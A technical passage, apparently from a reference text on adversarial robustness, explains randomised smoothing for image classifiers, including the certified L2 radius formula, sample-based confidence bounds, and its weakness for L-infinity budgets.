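| PV | Seven census variables | Certain upper and lower limits, apart from rounding errors |

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random samples to obtain a guarantee against every perturbation within a certain distance, but the guarantee is for a modified, "smoothed" classifier. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019. The smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every dimension of an image and returns the class that the original network assigns most often to the noisy copies.

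Suppose the network puts the noisy copies in class A with probability p_A, and p_A is more than ½. Then no perturbation with an L2 distance below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p_A) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p_A. It is 2.33 for a probability of 0.99, so with σ = 0.25 the radius R is 0.58.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates class A from everything else. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on A's side, the boundary is 2.33σ from the image, and the image has to move that far before half of its noisy copies land on the other side. No other shape of boundary allows a shorter move to change the majority.

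A program can't compute p_A exactly, so it uses a lower limit estimated from samples. If all 100,000 noisy copies are classified as A, p_A is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 0.95. Using ten times as many samples raises R only to 1.09. About one such certificate in a thousand may overstate the radius.

Sampling noisy copies of a single image is enough because the noise limits how quickly the smoothed classifier's probabilities can change. A grid search needs a Lipschitz constant for the network, but smoothing gets an equivalent bound from σ, whatever the network's weights. The method therefore works for networks that accept full-sized ImageNet images.

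The guarantee is much weaker for L∞ budgets. An L2 radius of 0.95 covers an L∞ budget of 0.95/√n, which is 4.4/255 for a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.6/255, less than one brightness level, for an ImageNet image. Huang and colleagues cite later studies showing that the radius shrinks towards zero in high dimensions for distances such as L∞.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. Suppose the original network misclassifies a single perturbed image at an L2 distance of 0.1. Random noise practically never produces that exact image, so R can still be 0.58, even though the original network's maximum safe radius is at most 0.1. To benefit from the guarantee, a user has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each answer. The network usually has to be trained to recognise noisy images first. More noise allows a larger radius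 but can hide the details that distinguish the classes.
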